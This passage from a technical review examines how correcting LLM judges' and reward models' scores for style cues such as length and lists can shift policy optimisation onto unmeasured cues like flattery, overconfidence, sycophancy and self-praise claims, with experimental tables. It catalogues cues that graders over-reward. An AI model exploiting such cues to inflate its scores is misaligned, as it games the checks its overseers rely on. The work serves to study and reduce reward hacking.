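The correction never eliminates the push towards flattery unless the two features correlate perfectly. But flattery grows only in the last row. Comparing $a_2(1-\rho^2)$ with $a_2+\rho a_1$ shows that, for positive weights and a fixed $\beta$, the correction increases the unmeasured cue exactly when

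$$-\frac{a_1}{a_2}<\rho<0.$$

If the judge gives more weight to the measured feature than to the cue, this range covers every negative correlation. Answers with many lists then tend to contain little flattery, so rewarding lists also limits flattery, and the correction removes this effect. At $\rho=-0.8$, the judge's raw score would have reduced flattery by 0.2, but the controlled score increases it by 0.22.

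Correcting a measured feature partly corrects an unmeasured cue if the two are positively correlated, but does nothing about the cue if they are uncorrelated. The main method of Ng and colleagues has this gap, because a reward model that ignores everything related to length can still reward flattery if flattery is unrelated to length.

If the analyst also measured flattery but corrected only for lists, using the multi-feature regression of Lamparth and colleagues, the correction would subtract exactly $a_1s_1$. Flattery would then change by $-\rho a_1/\beta$. At $\rho=-0.5$, it would rise from 0.1 to 0.6 instead of 0.45.

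### Which features go together

Features that a program counts are probably often positively correlated, since a long answer has room for more headers, bullets and exclamation marks than a short one. A correction fitted to length alone should therefore also reduce the incentive to add formatting in many cases.

Features that serve the same purpose are likely to be negatively correlated. A writer who breaks up the text with bullets has less need for very short paragraphs, and one who puts key terms in bold has less need for capitals. If a judge gives higher scores to text that is easy to skim, correcting for bullets would favour substitutes such as very short paragraphs.

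Some evidence also suggests that sycophantic answers tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 open-ended answers from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts, where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt (95% confidence interval 109 to 140). If a judge rewards both length and agreement, a length correction could make a policy more agreeable. The correlation may be weak, because 125 characters could be small compared with the ordinary variation in length. It also depended on the format, as the same models' separate yes-or-no verdicts showed no reliable link with length.

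Optimisation may also change how much a response hedges. Caveats add words, so a policy that learns to be brief may drop them and sound more confident, and reward models tend to score confident responses higher. The length-penalty experiment in the next section tests this.

The relevant correlation is the one across the policy's own answers to the same prompt. This correlation can differ between reference models, so the same judge and correction may increase a cue in one policy and reduce it in another.

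### The same distance from the reference

At a fixed $\beta$, the corrected policy also moves less. In the Gaussian model, its KL divergence from the reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta^2},$$

and removing the effect of lists reduces the variance of the reward. At $\rho=0$, the KL divergence falls from 1.18 to 0.68. A developer who sees the policy learning more slowly might lower $\beta$ until it moves as far as before, which here means reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.76. Every remaining shift then grows by about a third.

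| Correlation $\rho$ | Flattery, judge's score | Flattery, controlled score, equal KL | Quality, judge's score | Quality, controlled score, equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 1.53 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 1.32 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.0 | 1.18 |

With these weights, flattery now grows at any correlation from −1 up to about 0.2. Uncorrelated cues, which the correction did not change at fixed $\beta$, become stronger. But quality also improves, because the policy now shifts toward everything else the judge rewards instead of toward lists.

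Several common methods make this second comparison more realistic. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation gives exactly equal KL in the Gaussian model, and GRPO's standardisation within each group does something similar. Best-of-N selection also shifts the output distribution about equally far for a given N, whichever score it uses. With $\rho=0$ and N = 8, selecting on the judge's score raises flattery by 0.56 and quality by 0.93, while selecting on the controlled score raises them by 0.73 and 1.22.

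The ratio of flattery to quality does not depend on $\beta$. At $\rho=0$, the policy gains 0.6 units of flattery for each unit of quality both before and after the correction. The correction lowers the ratio from 1.1 to 0.45 at $\rho=0.5$ and raises it from 0.1 to 0.45 at $\rho=-0.5$. A rise in an unmeasured cue after style control can therefore mean either that the policy has replaced a controlled cue with the unmeasured one or that it has moved further along all the remaining directions. Measuring quality as well helps to distinguish these cases.

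### When lists and quality go together

So far, quality has been unrelated to formatting. Suppose instead that $q$ and $s_1$ have a correlation of 0.4, perhaps because the policy tends to use lists when its reasoning is thorough. Flattery remains independent of both.

The regression slope rises from 1.0 to 1.4 because it now includes 0.4 points that come from the higher quality of answers with lists. Subtracting the whole slope penalises lists by 0.4 points, and the quality gain falls from 1.4 to 0.84.

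| Amount subtracted per unit of lists | Lists | Quality at $\beta=1$ | Quality at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1.0, the judge's actual bias | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| 1.4, the regression slope | 0 | 0.84 | 1.36 |

At fixed $\beta$, even subtracting the judge's exact bias lowers quality, because the undeserved points for lists had been pulling the policy towards better answers. This does not show that the bias was useful, because at equal KL, removing exactly that bias gives better answers than leaving it in, while subtracting the full slope gives slightly worse ones. The best amount to subtract in this example is about 0.83 points, a little below the actual bias, because lists carry some information about quality that the judge's noisy score does not fully capture.

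An analyst cannot find that amount from scores and style features alone, because the slope would also be 1.4 if the judge's bias were 1.4 and lists were unrelated to quality.

If lists and quality are instead negatively correlated, the correction removes too little of the bias. A correlation of −0.4, which might arise because the policy uses bullets to cover gaps in its reasoning, gives a slope of only 0.6. The correction still raises the quality gain from 0.6 to 0.84 at $\beta=1$.

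### What the linear model leaves out

Lists are guaranteed to stay at their reference level only if the judge's preference for them is linear. Suppose a judge gives half a point for each list item up to four and nothing beyond that. On an audit set with equal numbers of answers containing zero to eight items, the regression slope is 0.25 points per item. After subtracting 0.25 points per item, a four-item list still earns one point more than no list, while an eight-item list earns nothing extra. A policy trained on this score would learn to write four-item lists, so it could still exploit the measured feature.

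Another assumption of the model is that the audit answers have the same correlations as the reference policy's answers. If the analyst estimates the slope on answers where lists and flattery have a correlation of 0.5, the slope is 1.3. If the correlation is −0.5 in the policy's own answers, training on the score controlled with that slope reduces lists by 0.6 and raises flattery by 0.75. With a slope estimated on the policy's own answers, training would leave lists unchanged and raise flattery by only 0.45.

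Cues that are rare or absent in the reference answers respond differently to $\beta$. A Gaussian feature always varies across answers, and its average shifts in proportion to $1/\beta$, but the odds that a yes-or-no cue appears grow exponentially with $1/\beta$. If one reference answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that earns two extra points, the phrase appears in 0.5% of the optimal policy's answers at $\beta=0.5$. Lowering $\beta$ by the 24% needed for equal KL in the earlier example raises that share to 1.9%, and halving $\beta$ raises it to 23%. A regression on a few thousand reference answers would be unlikely to detect the phrase.

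The formula assigns zero probability to any cue that never occurs in the reference. Real training is less strict, because an update that makes one kind of answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others, so the policy may begin to sample phrases it almost never produced before. But training for a limited number of steps may miss a rare cue that the optimal policy would exploit.

### The precedent in image classification

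Image recognition researchers encountered a similar problem earlier. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses the term "shortcuts" for decision rules that work on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For example, a classifier might recognise cows by the grass behind them.

Most methods for removing shortcuts had been tested with only one shortcut in the data. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset with two. Each picture shows a car with an object beside it, and the task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time, so a classifier can use an alley or a fire hydrant instead of the car. Methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut often increased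 reliance on the other.

They also found a natural example in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and classifiers had learned to associate it with cartons. When the researchers added a watermark to the test pictures, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

Training the same kind of network on pictures with altered textures, to discourage it from relying on texture, had mixed results. The watermark raised this network's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network, but it lowered overall accuracy by less, 17.3 points instead of 26.7. The difference on cartons also comes from only six pictures, because ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class. This comparison is therefore weak evidence that suppressing texture increased reliance on the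 watermark.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how such an effect can arise even if the classifier does not give the other shortcut more relative weight. In its linear model, each picture has a core feature, the object itself, and several shortcuts that are independent given the label. Editing the training pictures to randomise one shortcut removes that shortcut's weight and scales the other weights by a common factor. The classifier is right when the features pointing to the correct label outweigh those pointing to the wrong one.

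For instance, suppose the car has a weight of 2, the background 1.5 and the object 3. When only the object is misleading, the car and the background together outweigh it by 3.5 to 3. After the correction for background, the object outweighs the car by 3 to 2 and the classifier makes a mistake. The object's weight is unchanged, but the car has lost what Alavi calls "accidental support". Correcting for more shortcuts can never lower accuracy on the hardest group of pictures, where every shortcut is misleading.

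In simulations, Alavi's rule predicted the direction of the accuracy change in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. When he edited only half of the training pictures, so the covered shortcuts kept some weight, just 35% of the predicted drops in accuracy occurred.

Correcting a judge's scores for style can likewise remove a bias that happened to favour the better answer. Suppose the judge gives one answer 0.3 points for being better and 1 point for containing a list, and gives another answer 0.6 points for flattery. The better answer wins by 1.3 to 0.6. Once the correction removes the point for the list, the flattering answer wins by 0.6 to 0.3, and training reinforces it.

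The common factor in Alavi's model also resembles the contrast between fixed $\beta$ and equal KL, where the shifts towards all uncorrelated features grow by the same proportion. However, these image methods retrain the classifier, which can learn new weights, whereas subtracting a style term from a finished judge's score changes only the policy and not how much the judge rewards flattery. A reward model retrained with a style correction is more like the retrained classifier.

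### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of correcting one feature by comparing the optimal policies before and after the correction, at the same $\beta$. They check whether the average true quality or the average of any other spurious feature has changed. A feature is spurious if it provides no further information about true quality once the prompt and the other features are known.

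| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They also describe how the same correction method leads to different outcomes depending on which answers are in the audit set used to estimate the correction.

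In their example, the judge's score contains the square of the measured feature, so the judge prefers more of the feature above a certain level and less of it below. When the audit answers are centred on the reference average, the regression coefficient is 1.0. The correction then lowers true quality by 0.10 and changes another spurious feature, which is harmful substitution. When the audit answers are centred 1.5 standard deviations lower, the coefficient is −1.4, so the supposed correction rewards the feature. This second audit set misrepresents the policy, but true quality rises by 0.14 because the feature happens to accompany quality in the policy's answers, so the outcome is contaminated success.

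The other outcomes all occur in the model of lists and flattery.

| Case | Change in flattery | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho=0$ | 0.6 → 0.6 | 1.0 → 1.0 | No effect |
| $\rho=0.5$ | 1.1 → 0.45 | 1.0 → 1.0 | Neutral substitution |
| $\rho=-0.5$ | 0.1 → 0.45 | 1.0 → 1.0 | Neutral substitution |
| $\rho=0$, lists accompany worse answers | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.6 → 0.84 | Success |
| $\rho=0$, lists accompany better answers | 0.6 → 0.6 | 1.4 → 0.84 | Overcorrection |
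| $\rho=0$, equal KL | 0.6 → 0.79 | 1.0 → 1.32 | Contaminated success |
| $\rho=0$, lists accompany better answers, equal KL | 0.6 → 0.97 | 1.4 → 1.36 | Harmful substitution |

The second and third rows have the same label, although flattery fell by more than half in one and more than quadrupled in the other. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another spurious feature as redirection, even a decrease. With $\rho=0.5$ and equal KL, quality rises by half and flattery falls by more than a third. Most developers would welcome this result, but it counts as a contaminated success under the taxonomy. The size and direction of the change are therefore more informative than the label.

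The last two rows show that the outcome can also depend on the scale of the reward. To separate the effect of scale from a change of direction, Lamparth and colleagues propose rescaling the corrected reward to its original size on the audit set. In the Gaussian model, this is the same as the equal-KL comparison if the audit answers come from the reference policy.

Overcorrection can happen because the amount subtracted for a style feature is too large, in which case subtracting less would help, or because the feature is partly informative about quality, in which case removing it discards useful information. Measuring quality at several correction strengths can help distinguish these causes.

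Real measurements never show a change of exactly zero, so in practice Lamparth and colleagues ignore changes within the margin of error. Someone who tracks many features this way will sometimes find redirection by chance. The taxonomy can also miss real changes because it compares only averages. A policy that becomes more flattering on half the prompts and blunter on the other half would show no drift in flattery. The taxonomy also counts partly informative features, such as length, as relevant to quality rather than spurious, so it does not classify a shift of optimisation onto them as substitution.

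## What happened when corrected rewards were optimised

Most experiments that train on a corrected reward correct only for answer length, and nearly all use a trained reward model instead of a prompted judge. One policy trained with a length penalty became overconfident and less accurate, but other corrections produced shorter answers that judges rated about the same or higher.

### A length penalty in GRPO

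Lamparth and colleagues tested whether a policy that learns to be brief also learns to sound overconfident. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was the score from an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a fixed length penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens. They used $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. At $\lambda=8$, an answer 50 tokens longer than another needs a score four points higher to earn the same reward.

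After training, the policies answered 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and stated the probability that each answer was right. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 means that stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. To test for sycophancy, the researchers challenged each policy's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

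| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
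| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at $\lambda=8$ as harmful bias substitution. They suspect that the policy shortened its answers by dropping hedges, the effect anticipated in the previous section. The drop in AUROC also matters because it means the policy became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which no rescaling of the stated probabilities could repair.

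However, the penalty of 8 cut answers to well below their original length, which is more than style control would normally attempt. An accurate correction for length should leave answers about as long as the reference model's. The penalty of 4 came close, with 188 tokens compared with the reference model's 192, and none of its changes in confidence or accuracy is clearly distinguishable from chance. There was also little learned verbosity to remove, since the unpenalised policy had added only 12 tokens. One reason may be that training capped answers at 256 tokens, which left little room for longer ones.

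### Other explanations for the drop in accuracy

Between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=8$, overconfidence, measured as average stated confidence minus accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because the policy gave more wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 0.15, while average stated confidence rose by only 0.04. This suggests that the policy did not mainly learn to sound surer.

The shorter answers may have left out reasoning that had helped the policy find the right fact. This would fit the stable MMLU results, because the policy only had to give a letter on MMLU, with or without a penalty. But the usual wording of the TriviaQA test requires just a guess and a probability, which should leave little reasoning to cut. Comparing the lengths of the TriviaQA replies across penalties would help settle this.

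The penalised policy may also have refused more questions or given replies too terse for the grader to accept. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals. They consider them an unlikely cause because rescaling the confidence scores could not explain the lower accuracy, but this does not rule them out, because a grader would count refusals as wrong. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. At $\lambda=8$ the calibration error is 0.41 and the gap between average confidence and accuracy is 0.43, but the error cannot be smaller than the gap if both are calculated from the same answers. Some replies, perhaps those without a readable probability, may have counted towards accuracy but not calibration.

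The four runs at $\lambda=8$ must also have differed a great deal. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would give each run a margin of about three percentage points, but the interval for their average accuracy extends from 29% to 52%. Some runs may have lost much of their accuracy and others very little.

Substitution remains a plausible explanation. Confirming it would require showing that the answers scored during training became more confident and that the reward model gave them higher scores for it. Lamparth and colleagues measured confidence only on TriviaQA. As the missing test, they suggest regressing the reward on stated confidence among answers of equal length to the same prompt. They did not report formatting, so the experiment does not show whether the policy also used more bold text or lists.

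Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a length penalty in PPO to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4's preference for the penalised policy still declined late in training, and the researchers identified overcautious refusals as the remaining problem. Such refusals are nearly the opposite of overconfidence, but the researchers showed them only through examples and did not compare how often the penalised and unpenalised policies produced them.

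The other result concerns DPO, which has no separate reward model and instead uses an implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a length penalty to the DPO objective, and the policies wrote shorter answers. But in 11 of 12 penalised settings, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward on the policy's own answers. For ordinary DPO, the correlation with length was weak on the training data and became substantial only on the trained policy's answers, so a test on the training data would have missed most of it.

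### Removing the wrong length effect

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections with best-of-N selection. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models picked the highest-scoring one with and without each correction. The researchers fitted the corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on another, with 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K.

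The first correction, from Huang and colleagues, uses local regression to estimate the score expected at each answer length, then subtracts it. The second, from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), takes the average difference between the reward model's final activations for long and short answers to the same prompt, and removes that direction from the activations.

Across all AlpacaEval answers together, local regression cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so the table gives the average correlation within prompts. It also gives the length-controlled win rate of answers chosen with each correction against answers the same reward model chose without one.

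| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, local regression | Correlation, activation edit | Win rate, local regression | Win rate, activation edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Allen Institute) | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
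| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Local regression turned a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. This can happen when a regression on all the answers attributes to length some of the score differences caused by topic. Suppose the fitted curve rises by one point per 1,000 characters, but among answers to the same question, the reward model gives only 0.3 points for an extra 1,000 characters. Subtracting the curve then leaves a penalty of 0.7 points per extra 1,000 characters.

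Choosing the best of 64 answers magnifies the reversals, which look small as correlations. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of −0.228 makes the chosen answer about half a standard deviation shorter than average. Without the correction, it would have been about a fifth of a standard deviation longer than average.

On GSM8K, the error was in the opposite direction. After local regression, all five reward models favoured longer solutions to a given problem, and the four newer ones depended on length more strongly than before. Harder problems probably need longer solutions and receive lower scores. A curve fitted to all the solutions would then underestimate the effect of length on scores within a problem, and subtracting it would reward longer solutions to the same problem. Average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. The Allen Institute's model had the largest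 drop, 3.6 points.

These errors do not predict the win rates well. The smallest Skywork model had the largest reversal on AlpacaEval, yet its choices improved slightly. The Allen Institute's model did not score longer answers higher to begin with. Both corrections made its choices worse, even though the activation edit brought its correlation closer to zero. One lesson is to check how length affects a grader's scores within prompts before correcting them.

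The activation edit performed better overall, with higher win rates for four of the five reward models. GSM8K accuracy changed little except with DeBERTa, where it rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The edit's inventors helped run this comparison, which used Huang and colleagues' method at its standard strength without tuning it for each reward model. A weaker correction might have avoided some of the reversals on AlpacaEval. The re-tests show that a length correction can miss its target, but not whether selection moved to another cue, because nobody measured formatting, tone or confidence in the chosen answers.

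### Correcting other biases can leave lists worse

A reward model can become more biased towards formatting when developers retrain it to remove other biases. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) further trained the FsfairX reward model on examples designed to counter several biases, but did not explicitly target formatting. Zhang and colleagues compared the original and retrained models on their 200 matched pairs per pattern. The table shows how often each model scored the version with the pattern higher, where 50% is neutral.

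| Pattern | FsfairX | After OffsetBias training |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Links | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Emojis | 15.0% | 28.0% |

The preference for lists grew by more than 15 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. The mild preference for an affirmative tone turned into a stronger preference against it. But the other four patterns moved towards neutral, so the retraining improved more of these preferences than it worsened.

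The comparison did not include a control model retrained on the same amount of ordinary data. Lists may therefore have gained because the debiasing examples happened to favour them, or because any further training would have shifted unmonitored preferences. The comparison shows that a policy would have a stronger incentive to write lists, but no one trained a policy with this reward model to see whether it did.

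Zhang and colleagues deleted formatted examples from a reward model's training data, which left the model nearly neutral toward formatting. They then used its labels to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with offline DPO. The trained policy still used bold text and lists more often than before. They conclude that deleting data is not enough to remove the bias.

There is another explanation, at least for lists. In the linear model described earlier, training changes a feature according to its total covariance with the reward, including the part that comes from content. If the model's more detailed answers also tend to contain lists, a reward model that rewards only detail will still make lists more common. An increase in formatting after training therefore doesn't prove that the grader rewarded formatting itself.

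### Training on corrected preference labels

Length corrections have often seemed to help when judges compared the trained policies' answers at equal length. In an early example from 2024, Chen and colleagues trained policies on the score from ODIN's quality head, and GPT-4 preferred them to policies from ordinary reward models at comparable answer lengths. GPT-4 also favours formatting, so layout could account for some of the gain. Lamparth and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues (2025) later found that this kind of reward model failed more than twice as often as before the correction on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

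Shinoda and colleagues made a broader comparison, measuring several style features in the trained policy's answers. Two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, had both written five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst answer to each prompt, with or without a correction, and the researchers used DPO to train the language model on those pairs. They tested three corrections: a fixed length penalty, local regression on length, and their own edit, which holds neurons associated with five style features at their median values.

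The table shows the results for Gemma. The style figures are averages per answer on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. The bold text figure is the number of double asterisks, so each bold phrase normally adds two.

| Reward model and correction | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | AlpacaEval win rate, raw | Characters | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 48.4% | 40.2% | 1,323 | 0.42 | 14.8 |
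| GRM, none | 58.8% | 57.2% | 1,538 | 0.50 | 21.2 |
| GRM, length penalty | 61.5% | 50.0% | 1,194 | 0.66 | 18.3 |
| GRM, local regression | 59.9% | 55.6% | 1,446 | 0.62 | 20.0 |
| GRM, neuron edit | 59.2% | 56.6% | 1,511 | 0.49 | 20.1 |
| FsfairX, none | 55.3% | 58.6% | 1,612 | 0.24 | 18.6 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 61.0% | 54.6% | 1,346 | 0.24 | 15.3 |
| FsfairX, local regression | 60.6% | 51.3% | 1,289 | 0.20 | 14.2 |
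| FsfairX, neuron edit | 57.8% | 60.5% | 1,611 | 0.25 | 18.4 |

Both length corrections raised the length-controlled win rate by one to seven points for both language models and both reward models, but the raw win rate fell in seven of these eight cases. The AlpacaEval judge prefers long answers, so a policy that stops padding should lose raw wins even if its answers are just as good, although Shinoda and colleagues treat the drop as a harmful trade-off. The MT-Bench results are a better reason for caution, because GPT-4o, which showed little preference for padded answers in *Judging the Judges*, gave lower scores in six of the eight cases. None of these scores fell by more than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

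Correcting for length reduced the amount of bold text, mostly because the answers were shorter. With GRM and the length penalty, the answers had slightly more bold markers per 1,000 characters than without a correction (15.3 compared with 13.8).

Exclamation marks became more common after both length corrections to GRM, rising from 0.50 per answer to 0.66 and 0.62. Bias substitution would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. There was no similar rise with FsfairX, and with so few questions, a handful of answers with many exclamation marks could account for the difference.

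When the two answers in a training pair had different numbers of exclamation marks, GRM preferred the one with more 67.6% of the time without the length penalty and 59.0% of the time with it. Based on the labels alone, one would have expected the policy to use fewer exclamation marks, but it used more.

The neuron edit avoided this increase but also left most of the policy's style unchanged. It raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four combinations of language model and reward model, and raised the raw win rate in three. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, improved in three of four cases, by at most one point.

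Another test suggests that some of these gains may be noise. For Llama trained on FsfairX labels, the full edit of 1,900 neurons raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.8% to 39.5%. When the researchers left out the roughly 100 neurons associated with exclamation marks, the win rate was 37.1%, lower than with no edit. The edits for different features may interact, but variation between training runs could also explain this result.

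### Correcting several features at once

The experiment with Liu and colleagues' BiasReducer is the closest of these to multi-feature style control. BiasReducer can reduce a reward model's dependence on seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. The version tested here targets several of these at once.

The researchers used GRPO to train two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the scores of a Mistral-7B reward model before and after editing. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10 and assessed them for verbosity and sycophancy.

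| Policy | Reward | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The original reward made Qwen's answers 57 words longer with almost no gain in quality, while the edited reward added only 11 words and raised the quality rating by 0.29. For Llama, quality was the same with either reward, but the edited one produced shorter and less sycophantic answers. Best-of-N selection with the edited reward, from pools of 16, 64 and 256 answers, also reduced verbosity without a clear loss of quality.

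The results may differ from those of the length-penalty experiment partly because the corrections changed answer length by different amounts. Both policies trained on the edited reward stayed within about 4% of their original length, whereas the heavier penalty shortened answers by 11%. BiasReducer can also reduce the reward for confidence, so a policy that becomes briefer would gain less reward from sounding more confident.

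The main results test only attributes that the method can edit, such as verbosity and sycophancy. Lower values suggest that the correction worked on these targets, but they do not show whether the policies learned other behaviours that the method does not cover. The quality ratings would reveal a harmful behaviour only if Claude gave it lower scores, and a behaviour that both Claude and the reward model score highly could even raise the ratings. The comparison also gives no confidence intervals, so Qwen's gain of 0.24 points over the original reward is hard to interpret.

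### The missing experiment with an LLM judge

No published experiment appears to train a policy on an LLM judge's score corrected for several formatting and tone features. Wang and colleagues used a judge's score in GRPO, but they added a known bias instead of correcting for one. The results from length corrections and reward models are therefore indirect evidence, and some probably apply to judges better than others.

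The harm from the length penalty may be specific to length. Shortening an answer substantially may remove a fact, a caveat or a step in the reasoning, while a policy can stop using bullets and bold text without removing any content. A correction for formatting should therefore do less direct damage to accuracy. But a policy can present the same content in many ways, so it may more easily find substitutes for the penalised formatting.

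The error that Lamparth and colleagues found in local regression should carry over more directly to judge scores. Differences between prompts can appear as an effect of style in a regression, whether the scores come from a reward model or a judge.

Style corrections can also over-penalise good answers when an LLM judge's scale has a maximum, a problem that reward models with open-ended scales do not have. Suppose a judge marks answers from 0 to 9, and a correction subtracts 0.25 points per list item because lists usually earn that much extra. Two excellent answers, one plain and one with four bullets, may both receive the maximum of 9, but the correction still subtracts a full point from the one with bullets. As the policy improves and more answers reach the maximum, differences in the corrected reward come increasingly from the style term, and the policy learns to avoid lists even where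 the judge gave them no advantage. A rubric on which most answers meet every criterion would have the same problem.

Judges may also respond to different unmeasured cues. A prompted judge can respond to an answer's claims about itself, such as an assurance that it meets every requirement. Counts of headers and bold phrases would not capture such claims. Reward models can have the same weakness, but graders' preferences varied widely in the matched-pair tests, so results from one grader are a poor guide to which phrases will work on another.

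The existing experiments are also small. The policies had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and the GRPO run with the length penalty lasted only 600 steps. Wang and colleagues' policies took more than 450 steps to begin exploiting the bonus for self-praise. A policy might take much longer to discover a cue that is rarer or earns less reward, so the absence of substitution in a short run is weak evidence that it would not occur in a longer one.

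## Finding the cues that the correction left out

Even BiasReducer, the editing method by Liu and colleagues, covers only seven attributes, and a judge may reward many more. Developers could add features to the regression, but first they have to find the missing cues, and each added feature makes the correction harder to estimate.

### Candidate cues

A program can count some cues exactly. Others need a language model to classify the answer, and a few have no agreed definition.

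| Cue | Possible measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks | Count | Quotations and code also contain them |
| Paragraph breaks | Count of blank lines | Long answers need more |
| Words repeated from the question | Share of the answer's words | Restating a question can clarify it |
| Stock openings and closings | List of phrases | New wordings escape the list |
| Odd spacing | Count of repeated spaces | Code and tables need them |
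| Confidence and hedging | Classifier | Either may be justified |
| Warmth | Classifier | Some users want it |
| Claims to have met the criteria | Classifier | The claim may be true |
| Formal register | Comparison with a plainer rewrite | The rewrite may change the meaning |
| Sentence rhythm | None agreed | Many patterns could count |
| Word choice typical of the judge's model family | Classifier that guesses the author model | Models copy one another's style |

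The last row may matter a lot for LLM judges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that strong reward models favoured the styles of particular language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open reward models using word collections from psychology, and found that the values they favoured varied with the underlying language model. A judge could likewise favour its own model family's vocabulary through many small preferences, each too weak to notice.

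One possible measure is the probability that the judge's base model assigns to the answer. But fluent, correct text also tends to be more probable, so subtracting this measure could penalise good writing.

### Searching for biases with a language model

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose and test the candidates. They searched for biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the same reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used in their length-penalty experiment. The search ran separately on each of 20 topics:

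1. Several open models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model then proposes attributes that are more common among the high-scoring ones. The researchers do not tell it that they are looking for biases, because it might just name the familiar ones.
2. Another model edits answers to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible. The average difference in score between the two versions is the strength of the reward model's preference.
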